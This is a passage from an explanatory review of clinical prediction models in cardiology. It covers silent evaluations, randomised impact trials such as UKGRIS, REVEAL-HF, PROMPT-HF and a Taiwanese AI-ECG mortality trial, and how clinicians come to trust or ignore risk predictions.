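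A silent run would miss one source of such errors if it counted admissions the way CHARP does. CHARP's data include deaths from a national register, but hospital admissions only from Amsterdam UMC. Someone who has a heart attack and survives it in another city's hospital therefore counts as event-free, and the model may underestimate risk for patients who live far away. To check this, the hospital would need admissions data from other hospitals, at least for a sample of the low-risk group.

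### Six months at Great Ormond Street

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports live results for a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted whether a heart patient would stay for one to three days or for longer. From January to June 2024, it scored 1,052 admissions without showing the predictions to clinicians.

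| | Past records | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 88% | 78% |
| Short stays correctly identified | 79% | 70% |
| Long stays correctly identified | 91% | 82% |

The model made about 22 errors per 100 admissions on live patients, up from about 12 in the earlier test, so Rigny and colleagues are generous in calling the results consistent. The mix of patients had also changed. In the earlier test, 73% of patients had a long stay, so predicting "long" for everyone would have been right 73% of the time. The live figures imply that only a little over 60% of stays were long. Both times, the model was about 15 percentage points more accurate than predicting "long" for everyone. But the change in mix can't explain why the model correctly identified a smaller share of both the short and the long stays on live patients.

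Data leakage is one possible explanation. For past patients, the team assumed that diagnosis codes were available on the first day, because most children arrive with a diagnosis from another hospital. But NHS coders normally assign these codes after discharge, and some of the common ones in the data, such as acute pain and physical therapy, could well describe what happened during the stay. Timing may also explain the difference, because the model learned from the whole first day's data, whereas the live software made its predictions on admission. The paper tests neither explanation, and attributes the weaker results for short stays to how variable those stays are.

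Few other reports of cardiac silent runs from 2025 and 2026 give live accuracy, and the closest examples involve models that detect a present condition rather than predict a future event. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a three-month silent run of an AI system that searched 884 clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 0.75 for myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle). Overall, performance was again lower than on past records. In *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network*, Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues took a model that recognises normal ECGs and ran it on 10,369 recordings in a Brazilian service's live workflow. Cardiologists read the recordings without seeing the model's output, so the team could compare each result with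 a cardiologist's reading almost at once.

Titles can also mislead here. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a "confirmatory trial" of a device for intensive care, but the trial used records from 2021 to 2023. Across medicine, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical facts at the site. The review found no formal guidelines for silent runs. Project CANAIRI, an international group, is now writing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

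### How long a silent run has to last

A few weeks should be enough to find most faults in the data feed and to count the flags. Measuring accuracy takes longer. The rule of thumb is at least 100 events, and the time needed to observe them depends on how many patients the model scores, how often the event happens and how far ahead the model predicts. In the table below, the first two hospitals are invented, and the figure for CHARP comes from its average number of visits over the study period.

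| Prediction | Patients scored | Event rate | Time to include 100 events | Further wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within six months of suspected ACS | 50 a month | 10% | 20 months | 6 months |
| Deterioration on a ward within 24 hours | 30 a day | 1% a day | 11 months | 1 day |
| CHARP's two-year outcome | About 620 visits a week | 16.8% | 1 week | 2 years |

One week of CHARP visits would not be enough in practice, because the low-risk group matters most and has few events. If a fifth of visits fall into that group and 3% of those lead to an event, including 100 events in the group would take about 16,700 visits, which is six months of visits plus the two-year wait for outcomes. Great Ormond Street could finish in six months because it knew within four days whether a stay was short or long.

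*AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests that a hospital can get results sooner by measuring an earlier outcome that tends to correlate with the one of interest. Amsterdam could, for example, count deaths and admissions in the first six months. If patients with low scores did no better than the rest, that would indicate a serious problem. But good six-month results would not prove that the two-year probabilities are accurate.

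### When a hidden score points to a patient in danger

A silent model will eventually give a high score to a patient who then collapses. Before the run starts, the hospital needs to decide what its researchers should do if they see such a score in time to intervene.

There are good reasons not to pass on every warning. The patient receives the same care as without the model, and nobody yet knows whether the score works. For a rare event such as deterioration within 24 hours, most warnings will probably be false. Acting on them also spoils the test, because successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The simplest solution is to have the software store the scores for analysts to open later, in batches.

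A researcher checking live data may find something dangerous in itself, such as a very high potassium result that nobody has acted on. Keeping quiet for the sake of the study would be wrong, so the protocol should name a clinician to call. The researcher should report the potassium result, not the model's score. The analysts can then mark the case and calculate the model's accuracy with and without it. If an interim check suggests that the model often finds patients whom staff miss, that is a reason to start an impact trial sooner.

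### The first small live use

After a satisfactory silent run, a few clinicians can start to see the scores. DECIDE-AI, published as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), covers studies at this stage, with 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes its four concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors (how people use the system in practice) and preparation for larger trials. Researchers should state the intended patients and users, current practice, where the system fits into care and how it might affect patients, according to the checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* They should also report how many patients and users took part. Trust is not on the list because there is no accepted way to measure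 it, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*.

For CHARP, such a study might report how often cardiologists postponed a visit after a low score, how often they overrode the score and why, and what happened to the patients whose visits they postponed. It would be too small to prove that postponing visits is safe. If 100 patients had their visits postponed and none had an event, the true event rate could still be about 3%.

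The researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as success. Great Ormond Street ran a small pilot of a related tool, which showed intensive care clinicians three similar past patients for each of 25 new ones. The clinicians rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. Rigny and colleagues consider this a good result because, in their view, a very high rating would have meant that the tool told clinicians what they already knew. That reasoning leaves it unclear what score would indicate a more useful tool.

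A silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to a model, because they treat patients without using it. Once the model is in use, they might ignore a correct low score, or rely on a wrong one and postpone a visit that the patient needed. Selder and colleagues point out that CHARP's predictions reflect outcomes under current care, and that frequent visits may be keeping some patients stable. Everyone in a silent run still gets those visits, so the predictions could be accurate for two years and then become too low once cardiologists start using them to postpone visits.

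## Do patients do better when doctors are shown the risk?

In most randomised impact trials so far, patients did no better when doctors were shown their risk. Showing doctors the GRACE score made no clear difference to patients in England or Australia. Nor did showing doctors at four Yale-affiliated hospitals the one-year mortality risk of their heart failure patients. A large trial in Taiwan found fewer deaths when doctors received warnings from an AI-ECG model, but it is only one trial and its result is hard to explain.

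### Randomising patients, doctors or hospitals

If a hospital simply compares its results before and after it switches a model on, it can't separate the model's effect from the effects of changes in treatments, staffing and the mix of patients over the same period. Randomisation avoids this problem. Researchers then have to choose whether to randomise patients, doctors or whole hospitals.

Randomising patients is the most efficient option. The software shows the risk for some patients and hides it for others, so both groups have the same doctors and equipment. The drawback is contamination, where control patients also get some of the intervention. A doctor who has learned to work out a GRACE score can easily do it for control patients too. Contamination is less likely when only the software can calculate the risk, although doctors who get frequent warnings might become more watchful with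 all their patients.

In UKGRIS, Gale and colleagues randomised hospitals to avoid contamination, and because each hospital had to adopt the score as a whole. This choice costs statistical power. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar care and similar outcomes, so an extra patient from a hospital already in the trial adds less information than a patient from a new one. The usual formula for the loss is

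design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. UKGRIS had about 80 patients per randomised unit, and ρ for days spent in hospital was 0.015. The design effect is therefore 1 + 79 × 0.015, or about 2.2. For that outcome, the trial's 3,050 patients gave about as much information as 1,400 individually randomised ones.

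Recruitment can also bias trials that randomise hospitals. Staff usually know which group their hospital is in when they recruit patients, and this can affect whom they recruit. In UKGRIS, the GRACE hospitals enrolled 16% of the patients they considered, compared with 10% at the other hospitals. The GRACE patients were also at lower risk, with 24% in the high-risk band compared with 32% at the other hospitals. This could have made GRACE look better than it is, though adjusting for the difference in risk did not change the results.

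Some trials instead randomise when each hospital switches from usual care to the new method. These are called stepped-wedge trials. EMJ's *Rapid Heart Attack Testing and ED Stay* describes a recent example, PRESC1SE-MI, which compared two schedules of troponin testing for patients with suspected heart attacks. According to Clinical Lab Products, it covered 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries. Repeating the test after one hour instead of three was just as safe, but patients did not leave the emergency department any sooner. The trial did not involve a prediction model, but it suggests that giving doctors information faster may not speed up care.

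### GRACE in English and Australian hospitals

UKGRIS ran from March 2017 to December 2019 at 42 hospitals, which formed 38 units because some shared staff. Twenty units used GRACE with its list of recommended treatments, and 18 continued their usual care. The researchers looked at 11 recommended steps, including aspirin, early angiography and referral to cardiac rehabilitation, and counted how many each patient received out of those they were eligible for.

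| | GRACE hospitals | Usual care | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps delivered | 77.3% | 75.3% | Odds ratio 1.16 (0.70–1.92) |
| Cardiac event within 12 months | 34.0% | 36.2% | Hazard ratio 0.89 (0.68–1.16) |

A hazard ratio compares event rates in two groups, so 0.89 means the rate was 11% lower with GRACE. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but they are wide. The first interval is compatible with GRACE hospitals delivering between about 68% and 85% of recommended steps, and the second with almost a third fewer cardiac events. Quality of life and days spent in hospital were also similar in the two groups.

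Most of the cardiac events were readmissions, which affected about a third of patients. Only 3% to 4% died of cardiovascular causes within the year. Earlier angiography may do little to prevent readmissions, so counting them could have hidden an effect on deaths or heart attacks. But there was little sign of such an effect when these outcomes were analysed separately. The hazard ratios were 1.11 for cardiovascular death and 0.88 for heart attack, and both intervals included 1.

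GRACE had almost no effect on angiography, the treatment that the score is mainly supposed to guide. Among patients who should have had angiography within 24 hours, 12.9% did at GRACE hospitals and 11.9% did elsewhere. Gale and colleagues suggest that doctors doubted the evidence for such early angiography and overrode the score. They also say that GRACE increased referral to cardiac rehabilitation (66% of patients compared with 52%). However, the interval for that odds ratio runs from 0.92 to 6.68, which includes 1 (no effect), and GRACE hospitals tested heart function less often (54% compared with 65%). With only 38 units, differences like these can easily come from local habits.

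The GRACE score seemed to do more for patients with raised troponin, so the researchers looked at them again after at least 24 months. *Effectiveness of the GRACE risk score according to troponin elevation* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2025) reports an odds ratio for recommended care of 1.34 (0.84 to 2.13) for the 2,602 patients with raised troponin and 0.88 (0.52 to 1.47) for the 441 without. Neither figure is clearly different from 1. The ratio between the two, 1.52, is statistically significant, which means that the score did better in one group than in the other but does not establish that it helped either. Cardiac events did not clearly fall among patients with raised troponin (hazard ratio 0.89, 0.70 to 1.14).

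The subgroup result may well be a fluke. The original analysis tested nine subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely, and Gale and colleagues call the result exploratory. AGRIS, the earlier Australian trial of GRACE, found the opposite pattern, with better care only among patients *without* raised troponin.

AGRIS enrolled 2,318 patients at 24 hospitals between 2014 and 2018. In *Objective Risk Assessment vs Standard Care for Acute Coronary Syndromes*, Chew, Hyun and colleagues report that they stopped the trial early for futility, because it was unlikely to show a difference. The main outcome was whether high-risk patients received all three of early invasive treatment, at least four of five recommended drugs, and a referral to rehabilitation. At GRACE hospitals, 424 of 717 patients (59%) did, compared with 376 of 681 (55%) at the others, but little difference remained after adjustment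 (odds ratio 1.04).

Early invasive treatment, considered on its own, did become more common, at 91.8% of all patients compared with 83.6%. Prescriptions and rehabilitation referrals hardly differed. The extra procedures probably did not go to the right people, because the increase was among younger patients at lower risk. One of the trial's aims was to correct that kind of mismatch.

In AGRIS, 9.2% of patients at GRACE hospitals died or had a heart attack within a year, compared with 13.4% at the other hospitals, or about four fewer per 100 patients. With more than 1,000 patients in each group, a difference of this size would be statistically significant in a trial that randomised individual patients. But AGRIS randomised 24 hospitals, so the difference could reflect which hospitals were assigned to which group. The odds ratio was 0.66, with a confidence interval of 0.38 to 1.14, which includes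 no effect. UKGRIS, a larger trial, found no similar difference.

There is direct evidence that many AGRIS staff did not use the score as planned. In *Objective risk assessment vs standard care for acute coronary syndromes*, Gullick, Wu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people at five of the 12 GRACE hospitals. Staff found the paper form easy to use, but busy doctors saw it as an extra task, each new rotation of junior doctors had to learn about it, and emergency department staff did not see it as part of their role. Many forms were poorly completed. Two hospitals with some of the lowest completion rates declined to take part, so the problems may have been worse than the interviews suggest. In addition, about a third of the patients had ST-elevation heart attacks, which doctors treat without waiting for a score.

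### Risk estimates and drug reminders in heart failure

REVEAL-HF, reported in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022), tested a risk estimate with no recommendation attached. Between November 2019 and March 2021, the EHR automatically randomised 3,124 patients, so doctors could not choose whom to include. When a doctor entered orders for a patient in the alert group, a message showed the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. MDedge's *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes* describes a coloured bar beside the estimate, with five bands from very low to very high.

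The main outcome, death within a year or readmission within 30 days, occurred in 38.9% of patients in the alert group and 39.3% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the patient counts, runs from about 4 percentage points lower with alerts to 3 points higher. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

The alert did not change treatment either. In both groups, doctors prescribed the same heart failure drugs at discharge and implanted defibrillators about as often. In the high-risk band, they referred 15.6% of patients in the alert group to palliative care, compared with 23.4% in the other group. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the mortality estimates prompted doctors to discuss the end of life.

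Ahmad's explanation, quoted in Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), is that clinicians do not know what to do with a risk estimate unless it comes with a recommendation. Harriette Van Spall, a cardiologist outside the trial, offered other reasons in DocWire News' *No risk reduction with medical record revelation*. Many patients were at low risk, where an alert might reasonably change nothing, and many had heart failure with a normal ejection fraction, which has fewer treatments. Only 23% of the patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or below. For most of the others, a doctor who took a high estimate seriously would still have had few proven drugs to add.

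Ahmad also worked on PROMPT-HF, which tested an alert that recommended an action instead of giving a risk estimate. The researchers randomised 100 clinicians who treated many outpatients with heart failure. The 1,310 patients all had an ejection fraction of 40% or below and were not yet taking all four recommended classes of drug. When a clinician in the alert group opened the order screen, the alert showed the patient's ejection fraction, blood pressure, heart rate, potassium and kidney function. It also highlighted the missing drugs and linked to a ready-made order for them.

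The American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022) reports that 25.7% of patients in the alert group had at least one class of drug added within 30 days, compared with 18.7% in the other group (relative risk 1.41, 1.03 to 1.93). This means one more patient had a drug added for every 14 whose clinicians got alerts. Emergency visits and hospital admissions did not differ between the groups, but 30 days is too short for these drugs to affect them much. The clinicians all worked in one health system, and I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022) notes that industry funded the trial.

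Together, REVEAL-HF and PROMPT-HF suggest that alerts work when they recommend treatment. But the PROMPT-HF approach failed when many of the same researchers tried it on 920 hospital inpatients in PROMPT-AHF. In both groups, 34% of patients left hospital on at least one more class of drug. Only 11.2% were on all four classes at discharge, so there was still plenty of room to prescribe more.

MDedge's *EHR nudges a bust for boosting guideline-directed meds in acute HF* gives Ahmad's reasons for the failure. Several doctors share the care of an inpatient, and each may leave the long-term drugs to someone else, whereas an outpatient clinician is much more likely to be the one who decides on them. Many inpatient doctors prefer to stabilise the patient and start the drugs after discharge. They also get so many other alerts that they ignore important ones.

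### The AI-ECG trial in Taiwan

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an AI-ECG model that estimates the risk of death. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 of their patients in the emergency departments and wards of two hospitals. If a patient in the alert group had a high-risk ECG, the doctor received a text message within minutes. For the other patients in that group, the doctor could see the result in the record but got no message.

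The alert threshold was the 95th percentile of scores in an earlier reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 9% of those in the trial exceeded the threshold.

The researchers randomised patients, not doctors, so the same doctor could get alerts for some high-risk patients and not for others. They describe the trial as single-blind, which presumably means that patients did not know their group, since doctors saw the alerts. The main outcome was death, so the doctors' knowledge is unlikely to have biased how it was recorded. Contamination between the groups is harder to rule out. If the alerts made doctors more careful with all their patients, the trial would underestimate the benefit. But if doctors took the absence of an alert as reassurance, high-risk patients in the control group might have done worse than under ordinary care, and the trial would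 overestimate the benefit.

The table combines figures from the paper with the numbers of high-risk patients given in a conference abstract, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality* (Lin, Lin and Liu).

| Deaths within 90 days | Alert group | Control group | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients (8,001 and 7,964) | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
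| Patients with high-risk ECGs (709 and 688) | 16.0% | 23.0% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |

These percentages correspond to roughly 54 fewer deaths in the alert group, about 45 of them among the high-risk patients. Doctors got text messages only about those patients, so the benefit should be concentrated among them if the messages caused it. This pattern makes the result more believable than the overall hazard ratio does, because that ratio's confidence interval reaches 0.99 and only just excludes no effect.

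The alerts did not recommend a treatment, and the researchers asked doctors to take them seriously and decide for themselves what to do, Merschel reported in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). The flagged patients received more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, more ultrasound scans of the heart and more tests of blood electrolytes such as potassium. An abnormal potassium level can cause a fatal rhythm disturbance and is quick to correct, so some of this extra care could plausibly save lives.

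Heart problems account for only a minority of the deaths apparently avoided. In the high-risk group, 0.2% of patients with alerts died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% of those without. The researchers emphasise this reduction of more than 90%, but it amounts to about 1 death against 16, so other causes must account for about 30 of the 45 fewer deaths. In the control group, patients with high-risk ECGs were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis, so the model seems to detect serious illness in general. An earlier move to intensive care might well save someone with sepsis, but it is unlikely to prevent many deaths from cancer within 90 days.

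Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the benefit might have come more from the extra time and tests that flagged patients got than from the predictions. Both could have contributed, because the predictions decided who got the extra attention. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group in which doctors receive the same number of messages about patients chosen by a simpler method, such as age and heart rate. Topol also names the unclear mechanism as the trial's main limitation in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, but calls the trial a milestone for medical AI.

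Most of the researchers could also profit from the model's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals, and their institution has licensed it to a computer manufacturer. Fourteen of those hospitals were already using it by late 2023. The financial interest doesn't make the result wrong, but it is another reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. The closest comparison is *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial in hospital inpatients of an AI-ECG model designed to detect a weakly pumping heart. In that trial, 17.1% of patients in the alert group and 17.3% in the control group had an ultrasound scan of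 the heart, the obvious next test after a positive result. Death rates were also similar, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). The trial tested a different model for a different purpose, so it does not contradict the mortality trial, but it shows that sending doctors AI-ECG results is not enough to change what they do.

An AI-ECG alert seems to work more predictably when it feeds into an established emergency procedure. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, includes a Taiwanese trial of 43,234 patients in which a model alerted staff to ST-elevation heart attacks. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. The model detects a current heart attack rather than predicting a future one, and staff know what to do next and have a team ready to do it.

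### CoDE-ACS and RAPIDx AI

Emergency doctors face a related problem with troponin tests, which are now so sensitive that many patients have a raised level without having had a heart attack, for instance because of kidney disease or sepsis. CoDE-ACS is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a heart attack from the exact troponin level, age, sex, other illnesses and the time since symptoms began. MDedge's *Machine learning model improves MI diagnosis* reports that the model's developers trained it on about 10,000 patients at ten Scottish hospitals and tested it on another 10,000 from six countries. This external validation was unusually thorough, but it did not test whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

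RAPIDx AI, an impact trial of a similar tool, randomised 12 emergency departments in South Australia, six urban and six rural. In half of them, software gave doctors the probability that a raised troponin level came from a "type 1" heart attack, which starts with a ruptured plaque in a coronary artery, rather than another strain on the heart. The software also gave a prognosis and recommended treatments. The main analysis covered 3,029 patients from 2023 who had raised troponin and a suspected cardiac cause.

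Within six months, 26.0% of patients at the AI hospitals and 26.4% at the others had a cardiovascular death, a heart attack or an unplanned cardiovascular readmission. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.86 to 1.14). This null result is more informative than that of UKGRIS because the interval excludes a reduction in hazard of more than 14%.

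Care did change, however. Among patients the software did not classify as having a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% of those at the AI hospitals had angiography, compared with 9.4% at the others. Among patients it did classify as having one, 81.8% received a statin at the AI hospitals, compared with 68.0% at the others.

The main outcome unsurprisingly stayed the same despite these changes. Figures in the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) show that only 303 of the 1,568 patients at the AI hospitals were classified as type 1. An increase of 14 percentage points in statin use among them means about 42 more people on a statin. If these people had the average event rate of 26% and statins prevented a quarter of their events within six months, which is optimistic, that would be about three events out of 408, far too few for the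 trial to detect.

Avoiding unnecessary angiograms was also unlikely to reduce cardiac events. The benefit is fewer invasive procedures, so the question is whether avoiding them did any harm. In the trial's safety analysis, death or heart attack within 30 days was no more common at the AI hospitals (0.86% compared with 1.1%). But the analysis covered only patients who went home straight from the emergency department, and most of the avoided angiograms were probably in admitted patients. The similar six-month results are better evidence on whether avoiding angiograms did harm.

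### Why the results differ

The table sets out what doctors received in each trial and whether they treated patients differently as a result.

| Trial | Risk or probability shown | Treatment recommended | Change in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKGRIS | Yes | Yes | None clear |
| AGRIS | Yes | Yes | More early invasive treatment |
| REVEAL-HF | Yes | No | None |
| PROMPT-HF | No | Yes | More drugs prescribed |
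| PROMPT-AHF | No | Yes | None |
| Taiwanese mortality trial | Yes | No | More intensive care and tests |
| RAPIDx AI | Yes | Yes | Fewer angiograms, more statins |

Ahmad's theory is that risk estimates fail when they come without a recommendation. This fits REVEAL-HF, but UKGRIS and PROMPT-AHF included recommendations and had no clear effect, while the Taiwanese alerts had an effect without any. So a recommendation is neither necessary nor enough. A recommendation probably matters less when the appropriate response is obvious. Any hospital doctor who believes a patient may be about to die knows to examine the patient, order tests and consider intensive care, but there is no equally obvious response to a 40% risk of death within a year.

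Another explanation, that care was already too good to improve, is convincing for drugs in UKGRIS, where 95% of eligible patients got aspirin and 93% got a statin. It cannot explain why so few patients had early angiography, or why PROMPT-AHF failed when almost nine in ten patients left hospital without the full set of drugs. Room for improvement isn't the only thing that matters. In PROMPT-HF, the only class of drug with a statistically clear increase was beta blockers, which 84% of patients were already taking. Only 11% were taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, the class with the most room to grow, and the increase there was small enough to be due to chance.

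Small numbers are a serious problem in only some of these trials. AGRIS had too few patients to distinguish a large benefit from none. UKGRIS was designed to detect a 20% reduction in cardiac events, and its confidence interval still includes a reduction of that size. The results of REVEAL-HF and RAPIDx AI were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely. More patients would not have helped REVEAL-HF show a benefit, because the risk estimates did not affect treatment and so had no obvious way to affect survival.

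Doctors may also have ignored what they saw. The AGRIS interviews support this, and Ahmad considers it a possible reason for the results of both REVEAL-HF and PROMPT-AHF. In UKGRIS, staff recorded a score for more than 99% of patients at GRACE hospitals, so they evidently had the score but did not or could not act on it. Gale and colleagues mention in their 2025 analysis that hospitals may have lacked the staff or catheter laboratories to do angiography in time.

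The last possibility is that doctors learn nothing new from the model. GRACE adds up facts already in the patient's notes, whereas the AI-ECG model can pick up signs that doctors don't normally see. Chin Lin, who led the Taiwanese trial, told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given the obviously ill intensive care anyway. This is plausible, but the AI-ECG model's scores also correlated with age, heart rate and a standard early warning score, which doctors can easily check. And the risk-treatment paradox suggests that doctors often misjudge risk in ACS, in which case they should have learned something useful from GRACE. A more direct test would be to ask doctors for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and see whether care changes most where the two differ.

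None of these explanations covers every trial. The successful alerts all seem to have reached someone who could act at once and whose job it was to do so. The Taiwanese doctors got a message about their own patient within minutes, and the clinicians in PROMPT-HF could order the missing drugs on the same screen. In PROMPT-AHF, nobody in particular was responsible for the decision, and in UKGRIS it may have depended on whether a laboratory was free. This theory was fitted to a handful of results after the fact, so it gives a hospital reason to check who will respond to its model, but it isn't evidence that the model will then work.

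### Planning a trial that can give an answer

A hospital testing a model's effect on deaths would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, the overall difference in Taiwan. The Taiwanese trial had 8,000 in each group, so reaching statistical significance took some luck, even if the true effect is as large as the one observed.

The trial can be smaller if the model only triggers an alert above a threshold. The software can calculate everyone's risk but randomise only the patients who cross the threshold, sending the alert for half of them. Patients below it would get the same care in either group, so including them mostly adds noise. To detect a fall from 23% to 16%, the difference among high-risk patients in Taiwan, the hospital would need about 500 flagged patients in each group. If the model flags 9% of patients, the hospital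 would need to screen about 11,000 instead of enrolling 24,000. A larger sample would be safer, because first estimates of a benefit tend to be too high.

This design cannot show whether doctors become complacent about patients who have no alert. For a model like CHARP, which is meant to identify low-risk patients, the hospital would have to randomise those patients and show that the ones with fewer visits do no worse.

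Whichever patients it randomises, the hospital should record each step between the prediction and the outcome: whether the doctor saw the alert, what the doctor ordered, whether the patient received it and how soon. A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a difference in these steps than a difference in deaths. PROMPT-HF found its difference in prescriptions with 1,310 patients. Recording the steps also makes a negative result useful. If doctors never opened the alert, the hospital can change how alerts are delivered. If they opened it and ordered angiography but the laboratory was full, a better model would not help.

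## What makes clinicians trust or ignore a prediction?

Clinicians are more likely to act on a prediction they trust, but this helps patients only if the prediction is reliable. The aim is for clinicians to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, calls this calibrated reliance and notes that relying on a model too little can harm patients, as can relying on it too much.

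Suppose a model recommends for or against a heart scan in 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. One doctor follows 90% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, and makes the right decision for 74 patients (72 of the 80, plus 2 of the other 20). A second doctor follows 95% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, and makes the right decision for 88 patients (76 plus 12). The first doctor followed the model more often, 90 times against 84, but would have made 80 right decisions by following it every time. A hospital that only counts how often clinicians follow its model won't learn from that count which doctor makes better decisions.

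It is hard to tell from one patient's outcome whether a predicted probability was wrong. If a patient with a 10% risk of death dies, the prediction may still have been accurate, since one in ten such patients would be expected to die. A clinician has good reason to overrule the prediction if an input is incorrect, if the model lacks an important fact about the patient, or if local tests show that the model misjudges risk in similar patients.

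### What clinicians say they need

The most detailed interviews in cardiology concern a calculator for patients considering a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that supports a failing heart. The calculator estimates the chance of surviving one and two years with and without the pump. *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) reports 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators at six American centres.

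At first, some of the cardiologists doubted the quality of the data behind the calculator and whether the calculator reflected newer heart failure drugs. A validation study in a respected journal did not resolve these doubts. They became more willing to use the calculator after respected colleagues endorsed it at conferences, and after several months of use, most considered it accurate.

The clinicians could not have checked one-year survival estimates after only a few months, so they were probably judging whether the estimates agreed with their own. That is a weak test, because a prediction adds most when it differs from what the doctor already thinks.

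The cardiologists' trust in the calculator also made it harder to gather better evidence. When the researchers considered a randomised trial of its effect on patients' decisions, the cardiologists objected that it was already standard care and that withholding the estimates would be unethical. A hospital that wants an impact trial should start it before its clinicians regard the model as standard care.

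It also mattered who presented the results. Many cardiologists initially wanted to do this themselves, but most later left it to the nurse coordinators, one of whom said it added only two or three minutes to a session. Another coordinator declined to explain survival estimates to patients because she or he considered it outside the job, and that centre then stopped using the calculator. The interviews probably give too favourable a picture, since the interviewees were the project's local champions and advisers, and two of the three researchers belonged to the group that developed the tool.

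In *From diagnosis to management*, Idakwo (2025) interviewed five experts working in cardiovascular care, who said that black-box models inspire little confidence, that staff are not trained to interpret AI recommendations, and that it is unclear who is responsible when a patient is harmed. A survey based on those interviews received 91 valid responses against a target of 385. The study, which used data from late 2023, is more useful for identifying concerns than for measuring how common they are.

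Clinicians can also expect too much of a prediction tool. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* (Casey, Reed and colleagues, 2023), most of the 58 emergency doctors asked about a new tool with risk estimates and treatment advice believed it would improve patients' outcomes. Trials such as REVEAL-HF are a good reason not to treat that belief as evidence that it would.

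### Involving clinicians in design

Some of these doubts might not arise if clinicians helped to build the model. They know, for example, why a troponin result might be missing and which diagnosis codes staff use imprecisely. But published guidance rarely recommends using this knowledge. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, testing or reporting on such tools. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals. None of the 32 suggested involving them in preparing the data or in monitoring the tool after release, and no reporting guideline required input from clinical experts.

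When the frameworks do mention clinicians, they mostly describe them as users. A developer following this guidance might ask cardiologists whether a screen is easy to read, but never ask whether the model predicts the outcome they care about. The review covers guidance published up to September 2024 and does not measure whether involving clinicians improves models or helps clinicians rely on them more appropriately. Those benefits seem plausible but are still largely assumed.

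### What clinicians do with a prediction

A doctor can agree with a prediction and still do little about it. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at an Indiana hospital that used a model of 30-day mortality to flag 42 patients transferred from elsewhere. When asked, the patients' doctors agreed that all 42 were at risk of dying, but they rated the risk as mild in 17 patients, moderate in 17 and high in only 8.

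Clinicians planned a conversation about the goals of care, or a palliative care consultation, for 9 of the 42 patients, compared with 4 of 42 comparable patients from the month before the pilot. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the counts give about 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance.

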